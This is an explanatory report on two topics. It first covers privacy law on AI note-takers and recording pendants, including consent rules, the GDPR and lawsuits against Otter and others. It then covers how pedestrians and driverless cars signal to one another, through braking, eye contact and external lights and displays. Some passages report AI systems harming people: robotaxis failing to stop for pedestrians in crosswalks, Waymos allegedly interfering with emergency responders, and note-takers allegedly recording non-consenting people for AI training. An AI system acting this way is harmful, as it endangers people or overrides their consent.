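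Research on ordinary recorders and workplace surveillance suggests that people hold back when they are recorded or watched, but it deals with different situations. *Conducting in-depth interviews with and without voice recorders* notes that what people say after an interviewer turns off the recorder is often especially revealing. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), domestic workers in Britain described feeling constantly judged through smart home devices whose recordings their employers could review. Reactions to an employer's camera are a poor guide to how a friend's recording pendant affects a conversation, but they may be a fair guide to how people respond to a note-taker whose transcripts go to their boss.

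### Whose consent the law requires

US federal law lets anyone taking part in a conversation record it without telling the others, unless they do so in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. This is called a one-party consent rule, and Texas has one too. States can be stricter than federal law. California has an all-party rule, which requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

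Suppose Ana is in San Francisco and Ben, who runs the note-taker, is in Austin, Texas.

| What Ana knows and accepts | Federal law | Texas law | California law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing: Ben has not told her | Lawful, unless the exception applies | Lawful | Unlawful if the call is confidential |
| The recording, but not that the company trains AI on it | Lawful, unless the exception applies | Lawful | Disputed |
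| Both the recording and the training | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

Being in Texas may not protect Ben. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), staff in Atlanta had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them, which Georgia law allowed. California's Supreme Court applied California's rule, although it declined to award damages for past calls. The state's law now allows $5,000 for each violation, so ten secretly recorded calls with Ana could cost Ben $50,000. Using a tool that never stores audio may not protect him either because, as O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* points out, the law also covers learning what someone says without their consent. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*, the safest course is to disclose the note-taker and get everyone's consent, so Ben should ask Ana.

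The disputed case in the table comes from a lawsuit against SoundHound, whose AI answered a woman's call to a Chipotle restaurant. She heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but says it did not tell her that another company would receive her words and use them to improve its AI.

Under the GDPR, the European data protection law, a recording, transcript or summary about an identifiable person is personal data. Unless the use is purely personal, whoever is responsible for the data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the other person's rights do not outweigh, and must tell people what is happening. These duties apply however many parties consented, and Ben cannot consent on Ana's behalf. Consent is also a weak basis at work, since an employee can seldom refuse her employer freely. If the software uses voiceprints to identify speakers, the stricter rules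 on biometric data apply. National law can go further, and in Germany secretly recording a private conversation is a crime. An always-on pendant is hard to reconcile with these rules because it picks up colleagues, relatives and strangers whom nobody has told. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026) raises this concern under both the GDPR and wiretapping law.

### The lawsuits against note-taking companies

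The most important American case is against Otter. The lead plaintiff, Justin Brewer, never had an Otter account, but someone else's Otter bot recorded him on a call. On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims go ahead, which were brought under federal and California wiretapping law and Illinois biometric privacy law. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, as MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reported.

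Otter argued that it merely works for the host, so it could no more eavesdrop than the host's own tape recorder could. The judge found it plausible that Otter was a separate party, because the plaintiffs alleged that it kept conversations and used them to develop its own AI. The court decided only whether these allegations, which nobody has yet proved, could support the claims if true, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Clifford Chance therefore overstates the decision when it describes it as a ruling that Otter was an eavesdropper.

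A federal judge in Illinois reached a different result in January, according to the legal blog Inside Class Actions. The judge dismissed a claim against the phone company RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental, and regarded improving the AI with call data as "at minimum incidental" to providing the service. The two cases concern different products and partly different laws, but the courts disagree about how much it matters that a company trains AI on what it records.

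The suit against Granola, filed in July 2026, tests how the law applies when nobody can see the note-taker. It also challenges the federal one-party rule on the ground that Ben's consent would not count if the recording itself broke California law. Judge Lee found a similar argument plausible in the Otter case. If higher courts accept it, the federal rule will protect far fewer people who record calls with Californians.

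In the same month, a court dismissed a complaint about Google's AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that the AI had accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended the complaint. Richards (2026) reported in *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent* that Zoom has faced a suit over voiceprints in Illinois since September.

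### Asking first

Common practice falls short of what the stricter laws require. In the July survey, which a law firm commissioned, only 34.7% of the 167 workers who had encountered a note-taker said someone had always asked their permission, and 25.1% said nobody ever had. Professionals also forget to ask, or don't bother. In simulated psychiatric consultations, only two of eight clinicians said they had asked permission to record, according to *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*.

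The Ethics Centre's *Should your AI notetaker be in the room?* recommends asking people explicitly and recording only those who opt in. This takes time. One of the Toronto doctors needed two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit to explain the scribe to a new patient. Some doctors didn't mention or use it when they expected a distressing conversation.

People can also find it hard to refuse when asked for permission to record. If a manager asks ten people at the start of a meeting whether anyone objects to being recorded, a junior employee is unlikely to speak up. Asking in the invitation would let her object privately. It would also help if anyone could pause the recording, the transcription bot left when the host did, and someone read the summary before it was sent.

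A person wearing a recording pendant can't put a notice in an invitation, so she has to mention the pendant before the conversation becomes personal. If she mutes it, her friend has to take her word for that, so taking it off and putting it in another room is easier for her friend to trust.

### Recording as a memory aid

Many of the commenters Ma and colleagues studied thought that wearable recorders could help people with dementia, memory loss or ADHD. Someone who forgets what a doctor said could look it up later instead of asking a relative. Transcripts also let deaf people go back over a meeting in which several people talked at once. These are good reasons to record, and they seldom require secrecy. In *A digital advocate?*, researchers asked 18 people who had experienced homelessness in a rural area about recording their medical appointments. Twelve said they would record them, but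 ten of those twelve would do so only if they could record openly.

The benefit is less clear for people with ordinary memories. Five of the Toronto doctors found it harder to recall patients after they stopped writing their own notes, and one suspected that typing had helped her remember the details.

A memory aid can also store much less than a complete archive of the wearer's life. It could process speech on the device, keep only appointments and instructions, and delete the rest each night. It would still record visitors, and a wearer with dementia may not remember to warn them, but her family could put a sign by the door.

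## How people and driverless cars read each other in traffic

Drivers and pedestrians usually settle who goes first without speaking. The pedestrian judges the car's distance and speed and whether it is slowing, while the driver notices where the pedestrian is standing and whether they have started to move. Either may also look at the other, nod or wave. According to *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), which reviews earlier research, pedestrians generally rely on the car's movement first and then look for an explicit signal to confirm what they think it means. Pedestrians can still watch how a driverless car moves, but there is no driver to give them that signal.

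In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) writes that road users combine movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. For example, a driver who slows well before a crossing offers to let a pedestrian go first, and she accepts by stepping off the kerb. If she stays where she is, the driver may withdraw the offer by edging forward.

### What braking tells a pedestrian

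Suppose a car is 40 metres from a crossing and travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. At that speed, it will reach the crossing in 3.6 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second needs 5 seconds to cross the 7-metre-wide road, so she can't safely go unless the car slows.

To stop 5 metres short of the crossing, the car has 35 metres in which to lose all its speed. The braking this takes is

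*speed² / (2 × distance) = 11.1² / (2 × 35) ≈ 1.8 m/s²*

That is fairly gentle, and after one second the car has slowed only to 34 km/h. The pedestrian may not notice such a small change in a car coming almost straight at her. Even if she does, the car might be slowing for a junction beyond the crossing. The table compares some of the possibilities.

| What the car does | Speed after 1 s | Speed after 2 s | What happens |
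| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its speed | 40 km/h | 40 km/h | Reaches the crossing after 3.6 s |
| Brakes at 1 m/s² for the junction | 36 km/h | 33 km/h | Reaches the crossing after 4.5 s |
| Brakes at 1.8 m/s² to yield | 34 km/h | 27 km/h | Stops 5 m short after 6.3 s |
| Waits 1 s, then brakes at 2.6 m/s² to yield | 40 km/h | 31 km/h | Stops 5 m short after 5.3 s |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² to yield | 29 km/h | 18 km/h | Stops 19 m short after 3.7 s |

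The car that slows for the junction would reach the crossing while the pedestrian was still on the road. After one second, it is travelling less than 3 km/h faster than the car that brakes gently to let her cross. If the yielding car brakes firmly instead, the difference is about 7 km/h, which is much easier to see. The car that waits a second before braking then brakes harder than the gentle one, but during that second it looks just like a car that isn't going to stop.

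Firm, early braking is also a credible signal, like an apology that takes effort, because it would needlessly delay a car that was not going to yield. The car can brake firmly at first, then ease off and roll closer, so it doesn't have to stop 19 metres away. But passengers dislike hard braking, so a company that designs for their comfort may make it harder for pedestrians to tell whether its cars will yield.

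### How much eye contact matters

Many people believe they check the driver's eyes before crossing. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 357 people. Of these, 66% said they tried to make eye contact at crossings without traffic lights, and 79% thought pedestrians could do so through a windscreen. The researchers then showed half of them photographs of a car in different kinds of light and asked where the driver was looking. People said they couldn't see in 91% of answers at 15 metres, and in 60% even at 5 metres. When they did name a direction, they were right only about 60% of the time.

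In the example, the gently braking car has been slowing for almost three seconds when it is 15 metres from the crossing, and it has slowed to 21 km/h. A pedestrian has probably decided what to do by then. Drivers may be harder to see in still photographs on a screen than in the street, but the study casts doubt on people's accounts of how they decide. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that when a pedestrian looks towards the windscreen and the car slows, she concludes that she and the driver saw each other.

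Observations in the street also suggest that movement matters most. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) covers 701 interactions recorded at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Drivers rarely honked, flashed their headlights or gestured, and pedestrians rarely gestured either. Pedestrians who answered a questionnaire after crossing were more likely to report using the vehicle's behaviour than signals from the driver.

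The best evidence that eye contact makes pedestrians feel safer comes from *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2021). In this online experiment, 1,835 people watched animated videos of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. They held it 50% of the time when the driver was making eye contact and 31% when he wasn't. Whether the car was braking had a larger effect than eye contact.

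These findings are less contradictory than they seem. The car in the videos approached at only 13 km/h, and the picture was zoomed in, which made the driver easy to see. Participants also knew the study was about eye contact. The result applies best to slow traffic at close range, such as in car parks. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* also describes eye contact as important there. Elsewhere, eye contact may affect how safe people feel more than what they do. In one Wizard-of-Oz study that Onkhar and colleagues review, pedestrians felt safer when the driver looked at them than when he read a newspaper, but they did not start crossing at a significantly different time.

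Pedestrians also look at drivers to influence them. In a French field experiment by Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues, more drivers stopped for a pedestrian who looked them in the eye than for one who looked above their heads. This can work even if the pedestrian can't see the driver's eyes, because the driver can still see that she is looking. Her gaze puts no social pressure on a driverless car, though the car's software may use the direction of her face to predict whether she will cross.

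### A driver disguised as a seat

In 2015, California still required a person at the wheel of every self-driving car, so researchers at Stanford University disguised a driver as a car seat. *Ghost Driver*, by Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, describes the costume, which they made from wire mesh and papier-mâché. The driver looked out through dark, see-through fabric and steered from the bottom of the wheel. Sensors on the roof and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" made the disguise more convincing.

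Cameras recorded 67 people who encountered the car on the Stanford campus, 49 at a crosswalk outside a car park and 18 at a traffic circle with many cyclists. The researchers interviewed 30 people afterwards. Of these, 80% had noticed there was no driver, and 87% thought the car was driving itself. Nearly everyone crossed normally, and only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of the car.

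Both of them met the car on the second day, when the driver approached faster and braked later. He also stopped and then briefly moved forward just as people were about to cross, to imitate a car with unreliable pedestrian detection. Some people slowed down or stopped, and the two who walked around the car looked for a driver to clear up the confusion. The missing driver apparently mattered little until the car's movements contradicted each other. A human driver who had started too soon could have raised a hand to apologize and waved the pedestrian across.

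Crossing was easy because the car was leaving a car park where pedestrians had the right of way. The study also included no comparison with a visible driver, and people on a campus in Silicon Valley were probably unusually curious about the technology. They were also forgiving, and one person said that the same behaviour from a human driver would have provoked "a really negative reaction". People who meet robotaxis every day may be less patient.

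### The family who waved the car on

By 2023, real cars were making the mistake that the Stanford driver had acted out. For *The Halting Problem*, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one video, in which a family of four stands at the side of a residential street in the United States with no marked crossing. As the car slowed, the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car started moving too, and they jumped back onto the pavement. A person in the back seat rolled down the window and shouted, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

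The parents had offered to let the car go first. A human driver would probably have accepted by driving on, or refused by waving back. The car's long stop looked like a refusal, so the family reasonably assumed it was letting them cross. The software may have treated their long wait as a sign that they were staying put. Both sides then acted at the same moment, each responding to what the other had done earlier.

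*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) explains that when a driverless car blocks the road, other people also can't tell why it has stopped or whether it is yielding to them. If they hesitate and then move just as the car does, both stop again.

The footage is more than three years old, and the software has changed a great deal since. Enthusiasts also have more reason to upload a strange encounter than an uneventful drive. The study explains how these misunderstandings develop, but it can't show how common they are now or were when the footage was recorded.

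### Do current cars still hesitate?

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has made its cars less timid. A senior manager told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Bindley said in WRVO's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that Waymos used to yield whenever they reached a four-way stop at the same time as another driver. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to take its turn.

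There is also evidence that driverless cars continue to hesitate. Brown, who has filmed them in the United States, said in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (updated March 2026) that they still took a very long time to decide whether to go at four-way junctions, and sometimes started at the same moment as another car and then stopped again. Some of his recordings may predate Waymo's changes, but passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) also found robotaxis overly cautious, easy for other drivers to cut off and poor at judging what pedestrians meant to do.

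Waymo's cars in San Francisco have probably become less hesitant since 2023, but this doesn't necessarily make them easier to read. Marc Schreiber told Bindley he was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. Many human drivers do the same, but he had learned to expect more caution from a Waymo. Human drivers differ from one another and change their habits slowly, but a software update can quickly change how a whole fleet drives, so what a pedestrian has learned about one company's cars can become wrong about all of them at once.

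Smooth driving can also be hard to interpret. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (Elayan and Kontar, 2025) used overhead recordings of cars turning left at junctions in Washington, D.C. The automated cars generally began slowing earlier than human drivers did and braked more smoothly. The study found 23 cases in which a pedestrian started walking, slowed down and sped up again while a turning car was within 15 metres. Nine of these involved automated cars. In several of the nine, the pedestrian slowed as the car entered the junction, although the car made no sudden movement. Elayan and Kontar suggest that the pedestrians saw no clear braking and so no sign that the car would yield. Without the total number of encounters, however, nobody can tell whether automated cars caused hesitation more often.

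Slower machines have similar problems. Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University rode self-driving shuttle buses and filmed how people responded to them. She told Stockholm University that stopping may be the safest choice technically but can cause new trouble, especially when people have just made room for the bus to go. Pelikan, Brown and Broth also recorded six hours of video of cleaning robots at a European airport. The robots avoided collisions well enough, but their sudden stops sometimes left passengers unsure whether to walk on or wait.

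### Waves, police officers and sirens

Driverless cars also have to interpret people's gestures. The software has to detect the person, recognize the movement and work out whom it is meant for. The last step is often the hardest, because a woman who raises her arm at the kerb might be asking the car to stop, thanking it, hailing the taxi behind it or greeting a friend across the road.

Companies say their cars recognize some gestures. GovTech's *Self-driving cars can now read what?* reported in February 2019 that Waymo had been teaching its cars to read hand signals since 2016. In a Waymo video, a car stops at a broken traffic light, identifies a police officer directing traffic and waits for the officer's signal before driving on. Waymo's *National Safety Month* also says that autonomous driving technology is built to recognize cyclists' hand signals.

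Police officers and cyclists use a small set of agreed signals, usually in predictable places, but the family's wave had no fixed meaning. *Google's driverless car will yield to cyclists, pedestrians*, an older Roads & Bridges article, called the technology "ostensibly capable" of understanding a pedestrian who waves a car past. The family's experience shows that a car on the road could still get this wrong years later. A company's video of one success is also weak evidence of how reliable the software is.

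Waymo's cars respond to police in some situations. In September 2025, two officers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and switched on their patrol car's lights. The Waymo pulled over, its window rolled down, and a human operator apologized over a speaker, Bindley reported.

Emergencies are harder for driverless cars, because officers and firefighters may improvise signals or need a car to do something normally illegal. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) describes a CNN investigation into hundreds of incidents in which Waymos allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians or interfered with emergency responders. A misread gesture is only one possible cause of these incidents, and the total doesn't show how common they are without the number of trips in which nothing went wrong.

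### One step into the crosswalk

In December 2024, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that robotaxis often failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. He filmed more than a dozen Waymos driving past in one week, according to Ionescu's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (2024). He would take one step off the kerb and wait to see if the car stopped. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes him as saying that he tried this more than 20 times and the cars stopped about three times in ten. He couldn't work out why they stopped sometimes and not others.

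Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including whether the person is moving forward, as well as the speed and proximity of other vehicles. A car might not stop if the cars beside it weren't yielding. The company acknowledged that it could improve how its cars interact with pedestrians, but did not admit to breaking the law.

The reply points to a serious flaw in using forward motion as evidence that a pedestrian intends to cross. A careful pedestrian puts one foot on the road to show she wants to cross, then stops until she is sure the car is slowing. If the software takes her stopping as a sign that she isn't going to cross, the car keeps its speed and she keeps waiting. Fowler could make the cars stop by darting into the road, which means they responded better to reckless behaviour than to caution.

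The road's speed limit of 35 miles per hour made the problem worse. At that speed, a car 40 metres away arrives in about 2.6 seconds, and stopping 5 metres short requires braking at 3.5 m/s², twice as hard as in the earlier example. The software therefore has to decide much sooner, with less evidence of what the pedestrian will do.

Human drivers also drove through the crosswalk, according to *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) analysed a different set of observations, in which drivers at junctions without signals yielded to 54% of pedestrians with strollers or small children and to 51% of groups of more than two people. Three stops in ten may therefore not be unusual for the road. But Fowler argued that California law requires cars to stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk, whatever a company's software predicts.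 Phil Koopman, who researches autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, added that robotaxis could encourage other drivers to stop by stopping conspicuously themselves.

Fowler tested one crosswalk, and Waymo has since changed its software. The company reported in 2025 that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. This is important evidence of safety, but crash figures don't include the pedestrian who waits for five cars to pass or the family that jumps back onto the pavement.

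### Testing, blocking and honking

If a car always stops for people, they have little reason to wait for it. Robotics researchers call the result the freezing robot problem, because a machine that yields to everyone may hardly move in a crowd. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose waiting costs a pedestrian 3 seconds, and she would dislike a frightening near miss as much as losing 60 seconds. She does better to wait if

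*chance that the car keeps going × 60 > 3*

The car therefore has to keep going slightly more than 5% of the time to give the pedestrian a reason to wait. If she knows that it always yields, she should walk.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a more elaborate version of this idea. In their model, the pedestrian and the car repeatedly choose between fast and slow as they approach the same point. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that neither will. The researchers programmed a small self-driving vehicle to follow this strategy and had 27 people cross in front of it 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps so that they slowed down by a similar amount.

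Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested moments. Their behaviour fitted the model best if they regarded a collision as no worse than a 3-second delay, which is implausible on a real road but understandable with a vehicle moving below walking pace. The safety operator made three emergency stops, and the participants involved all said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that protection. The experiment therefore shows how people treat a machine they don't expect to hurt them, and applying the 3-second figure to traffic would be risky.

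Soni and Fox suggest that a car might not need to threaten a collision to make pedestrians give way, because people also dislike a vehicle coming too close. Using that discomfort could keep traffic moving, but it would mean designing cars to intimidate pedestrians, including children and people who walk slowly. This would be especially hard to justify at a crosswalk where the pedestrian has the right of way.

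People don't always take advantage of machines. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians yielded more often to automated cars than to human drivers in dangerous encounters, although a computer model had generated them. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2025), Cheon and Shin followed delivery robots for a week in each of two Seoul districts where the robots had operated for more than a year. Pedestrians consistently made way for the robots, which sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request. But people also touched the robots freely, fiddled with their antennas and sometimes opened their food compartments. They apparently treated the robots as obstacles to walk around and did not give them the personal space they gave one another.

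Some people block driverless cars on purpose. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis in protest by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. People who stand in front of a car can also trap its passenger, because the car waits rather than risk hitting them. The following year, two men in the city stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number, and the car stayed where it was. A human driver could have reversed, shouted or judged that the men would move.

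*Honking at Waymos* (Plocek, 2026) describes a driver who honked at a Waymo that was blocking traffic while it dropped off passengers. An onlooker called out that there was no driver to hear. Plocek sided with the honking driver, because Waymo's cars can detect horns and the company ought to know when its cars annoy people. He assumes that the company receives a record of the honk, which may be wrong. A human driver could have waved to show that he had heard.

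## Lights, displays and sounds that replace the driver's signals

Engineers have tried for more than a decade to give driverless cars a substitute for the driver's wave. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent the company applied for in 2013, describes a car that detects a pedestrian, chooses a response and signals it with a sign, lights or a loudspeaker. Researchers call such a device an external human–machine interface, or eHMI. The plainer term "external display" here covers sounds as well as lights, screens and projections.

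An external display can show that the car is driving itself, that it has detected someone, or what it will do next. A pedestrian who knows only that the car is driving itself can stop looking for a driver's face, but she doesn't know whether the car will stop. A car that shows it has detected her may still go first, and one that shows it is stopping may be stopping for somebody else. A driver's nod is hard to replace because it can tell her both that he has seen her and that he will wait.

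Some displays respond to what people do. De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, describe an experiment in which a simulated car displayed the words "I SEE YOU" in response to a pedestrian's hand gesture, so that people could stop gesturing sooner. A display can also show what the car has detected, for example by warning the driver behind that someone is crossing in front.

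### What each type can show

*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025. Lights were the most common design, appearing in 163 publications, followed by screens in 153. Eyes, smiles and other humanlike features appeared in 47, sounds in 44 and projections onto the road in 37.

| Type | What it can show | How it can fail |
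| --- | --- | --- |
| Light band | That the car is driving itself or, by pulsing, that it is giving way | People have to learn the code, and some take the lights for sensors |
| Text | Almost anything, such as "STOPPING" | People may be too far away to read it, or not know the language |
| Symbol | That the car is giving way, for example with a walking figure | It looks like a traffic sign, so people may take it as permission |
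| Projection on the road | Where the car will stop, or a crossing in front of it | Bad weather or bright light can hide it |
| Animated eyes or a smile | Whom the car has noticed, or that it is giving way | People may not know what a look or a smile promises |
| Sound or speech | A message for someone who can't see the car or isn't looking | Traffic drowns it out, deaf people miss it, and several cars may speak at once |

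Some designs go well beyond traffic signals. In the virtual-reality study *From Passersby to Placemaking* (Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues, 2026), 25 people encountered a car whose body glowed, one that projected waves onto the ground and one that made the paving respond as it passed.

In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to compare six visual displays. Six participants were deaf or hard of hearing, and the others were mostly researchers and designers. They preferred the simpler designs, ranking a light bar first (average rank 2.25), text second (2.50) and a symbol third (2.58). A projection came fourth and a smile fifth.

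The least popular display, with an average rank of 5.50, was a small marker on the windscreen that pointed at a pedestrian to show that the car had detected her. This is surprising, because Tran and colleagues found broad agreement that pedestrians need some replacement for eye contact. People may have disliked this particular marker rather than the idea behind it, since a small coloured square doesn't clearly show attention.

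Designers often choose cyan, a blue-green, because red and green already mean stop and go. But de Winter and Dodou note that people can confuse some shades of cyan with green, so pedestrians might mistake a light meant to describe the car for permission to cross.

### "I am stopping" or "you may cross"

The reviews that Tran and colleagues compared mostly recommend that a display describe what the car is doing and leave the decision to the pedestrian. Participants in some experiments preferred direct instructions, though. There is a reasonable case for these, since people understand "WALK" immediately but have to learn what a pulsing light means. Pedestrian traffic lights also give instructions, and hardly anyone objects. However, traffic lights signal drivers in every lane to stop, and a car displaying "WALK" can't stop the traffic in other lanes.

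Suppose a driverless car stops for Ruth, who is waiting at the kerb on its side of a two-lane street, and displays "CROSS". Tom sees the sign from the opposite kerb. A cyclist coming the other way also sees it and wants to turn left, just past the crossing, in front of the car. Each lane is 3.5 metres wide, so a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second needs 2.5 seconds to cross one. The cyclist is 10 metres from the crossing and rides at 5 metres per second, so she will reach it in 2 seconds.

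| Who sees the sign | What happens if they all obey "CROSS" | What "STOPPING" would tell them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | She is still in the car's lane when the cyclist reaches the crossing | The car's lane will be clear, but she has to check the other one |
| Tom | He is still in the cyclist's lane when she reaches him | The car will stop, but he has to check the lane in front of him first |
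| The cyclist | She thinks the car is letting her turn, and rides into Tom | The car will stop, but she has to check the crossing |

The instruction is safe for Ruth but dangerous for the other two, even though the car has acted as it signalled. "STOPPING" is true for all three and doesn't tell Tom to walk in front of the cyclist, though he may still not look for her.

Responsibility is another reason to avoid instructions. If a car tells a pedestrian to cross and a van in the next lane hits her, the carmaker may share the blame. Participants in Xu and colleagues' focus groups raised this concern, and one said that "the choice has to be down to the pedestrian".

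Messages that describe what the car is doing can also be unclear. "STOPPING" doesn't tell Ruth whether the car will stop before the crossing or behind a queue just beyond it. A line projected onto the road could show her where. People can also be unsure whether a short message describes the car or instructs the pedestrian. De Winter and Dodou list studies in which people misunderstood the word "GO", arrows and a red lamp in this way.

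People can also take a signal that describes what the car is doing as advice. In a later experiment by Xu and colleagues, a walking figure appeared when the car had stopped. The researchers had meant to avoid giving instructions, but seven of the 32 participants said they treated the figure like a traffic sign and followed it.

### How displays change when people go

In that virtual reality experiment, participants, half of whom were deaf or hard of hearing, crossed a street where one car in ten in the nearer lane was driverless, and only that car would stop for them. The researchers measured how long people took to step into the road after the car began to slow.

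| Visual display | Average time before stepping out |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.1 s |
| Light strip | 6.4 s |
| Light strip and symbol | 6.1 s |
| Light strip and text | 6.0 s |

The light strip alone saved 0.7 seconds, and adding text or a symbol saved about 0.3 seconds more, although the differences between the three displays were not statistically significant. Participants trusted the car more when text or a symbol accompanied the light. Some said they had to guess what the light meant when it appeared alone. Xu and colleagues recommend combining light with text, because people can see the light from far away and read the words as the car gets closer. But one participant pointed out that English is not the preferred language of some deaf people who sign.

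In half of the conditions, the car also announced that it was slowing down and then that it had stopped. The announcements made people feel safer but did not change when they stepped out. Only nine of the 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants said they could hear them, and none of the four who used sign language could reliably make out the words. One of those four heard the message when the researchers replayed it through a headset afterwards. The researchers suspect this participant had been concentrating too hard on the crossing to notice it earlier.

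The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the car for 4.95 seconds, compared with 3.32 for the others. The researchers plausibly attribute the difference to caution, but the deaf and hard-of-hearing group was also 20 years older on average.

Most research on external displays concerns pedestrians, but in *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people take the roles of pedestrian, driver and cyclist in virtual reality. In some scenes, the driverless car had a cyan light band on all four sides that blinked to show it was giving way.

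The light band improved people's ratings in all three roles (driver, cyclist and pedestrian). Average perceived safety rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3, trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5, and mental demand fell from 10.2 to 7.8 out of 20. With the band, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner and cyclists 1.4 seconds later, while pedestrians' timing did not change significantly.

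The drivers wanted to turn left at a junction without signs or lights, where German rules left each of three cars waiting for another. Movement alone could not easily break this deadlock, but a signal from the driverless car could. The cyclists had right of way and were riding straight on while driverless cars waited to turn across their path. In two of the three versions of this scene, they looked at the cars more when the light band was present, so the display may have slowed them by drawing their attention. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve everybody. The ratings support this, but the cyclists' delay suggests that a reassuring display can also distract.

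According to the paper, nobody explained the signal to participants, but the instructions in its appendix told them that the strip would blink when the car intended to let them cross, so the results can't show that people would understand the light without an explanation. The car that participants were waiting for also always gave way, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, so neither experiment tested whether a display helps people stay put when a driverless car isn't going to stop.

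An earlier virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, which de Winter and Dodou describe, did include cars that kept going. Participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Displays made them feel safer when the car was stopping and less safe when it wasn't. The greatest benefit came when the display changed 50 metres away, 15 metres before the car began to brake. At 40 km/h, a car covers that distance in

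*15 / 11.1 ≈ 1.4 seconds*

A display can give a pedestrian extra time by signalling before the car slows down, which the car's movement can't do. This is the strongest practical argument for a display. Some of Colley's participants complained that the light came on too late, and Colley and colleagues recommend showing the signal three to five seconds before the car arrives.

### When the display is wrong

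Pedestrians who act on a car's early signal that it will stop are trusting it before they can check it. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2022), 60 people each made 50 crossings in a simulator that surrounded them with projected images. The cars used a light strip to show that they would stop. On the 19th encounter, the strip came on but the car kept going. De Winter and Dodou report that many participants stepped into the road and some walked into the virtual car.

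The participants had good reason to trust the light, which had been reliable until then. Greater reliability would not necessarily make people more careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a display is wrong once in 100,000 times. Someone who relies on it ten times a day would see about one mistake every 27 years and have little reason to keep checking the car's speed. But in a city where such displays give a million signals a week, about ten of them would be wrong.

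A company could prevent many false signals by turning the light on only after the car has begun to brake. The pedestrian would then lose the extra 1.4 seconds, but the light could still draw her attention to gentle braking.

Even this precaution wouldn't prevent a misunderstanding that Kaleefathullah and colleagues consider possible on real roads. A car could fail to detect one pedestrian and drive past them while signalling that it will stop for another further down the street. The display would be working properly, but the first pedestrian might think the car was stopping for them.

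Few studies look at such failures. Tran and colleagues counted 14 publications on malfunctions, misleading signals, excessive trust or similar problems, and 13 on what happens as people get used to displays.

### Why virtual reality gives clearer results than the road

In a typical virtual-reality experiment, one person waits for one car and has nothing else to do. The researcher controls the weather, the traffic and how the car brakes, so small differences in timing are easier to detect. Participants also expect the car to matter, and they may have just read an explanation of its lights. On a real street, a pedestrian might be talking to a friend or watching a bus, and sunlight might be reflecting off the car's display.

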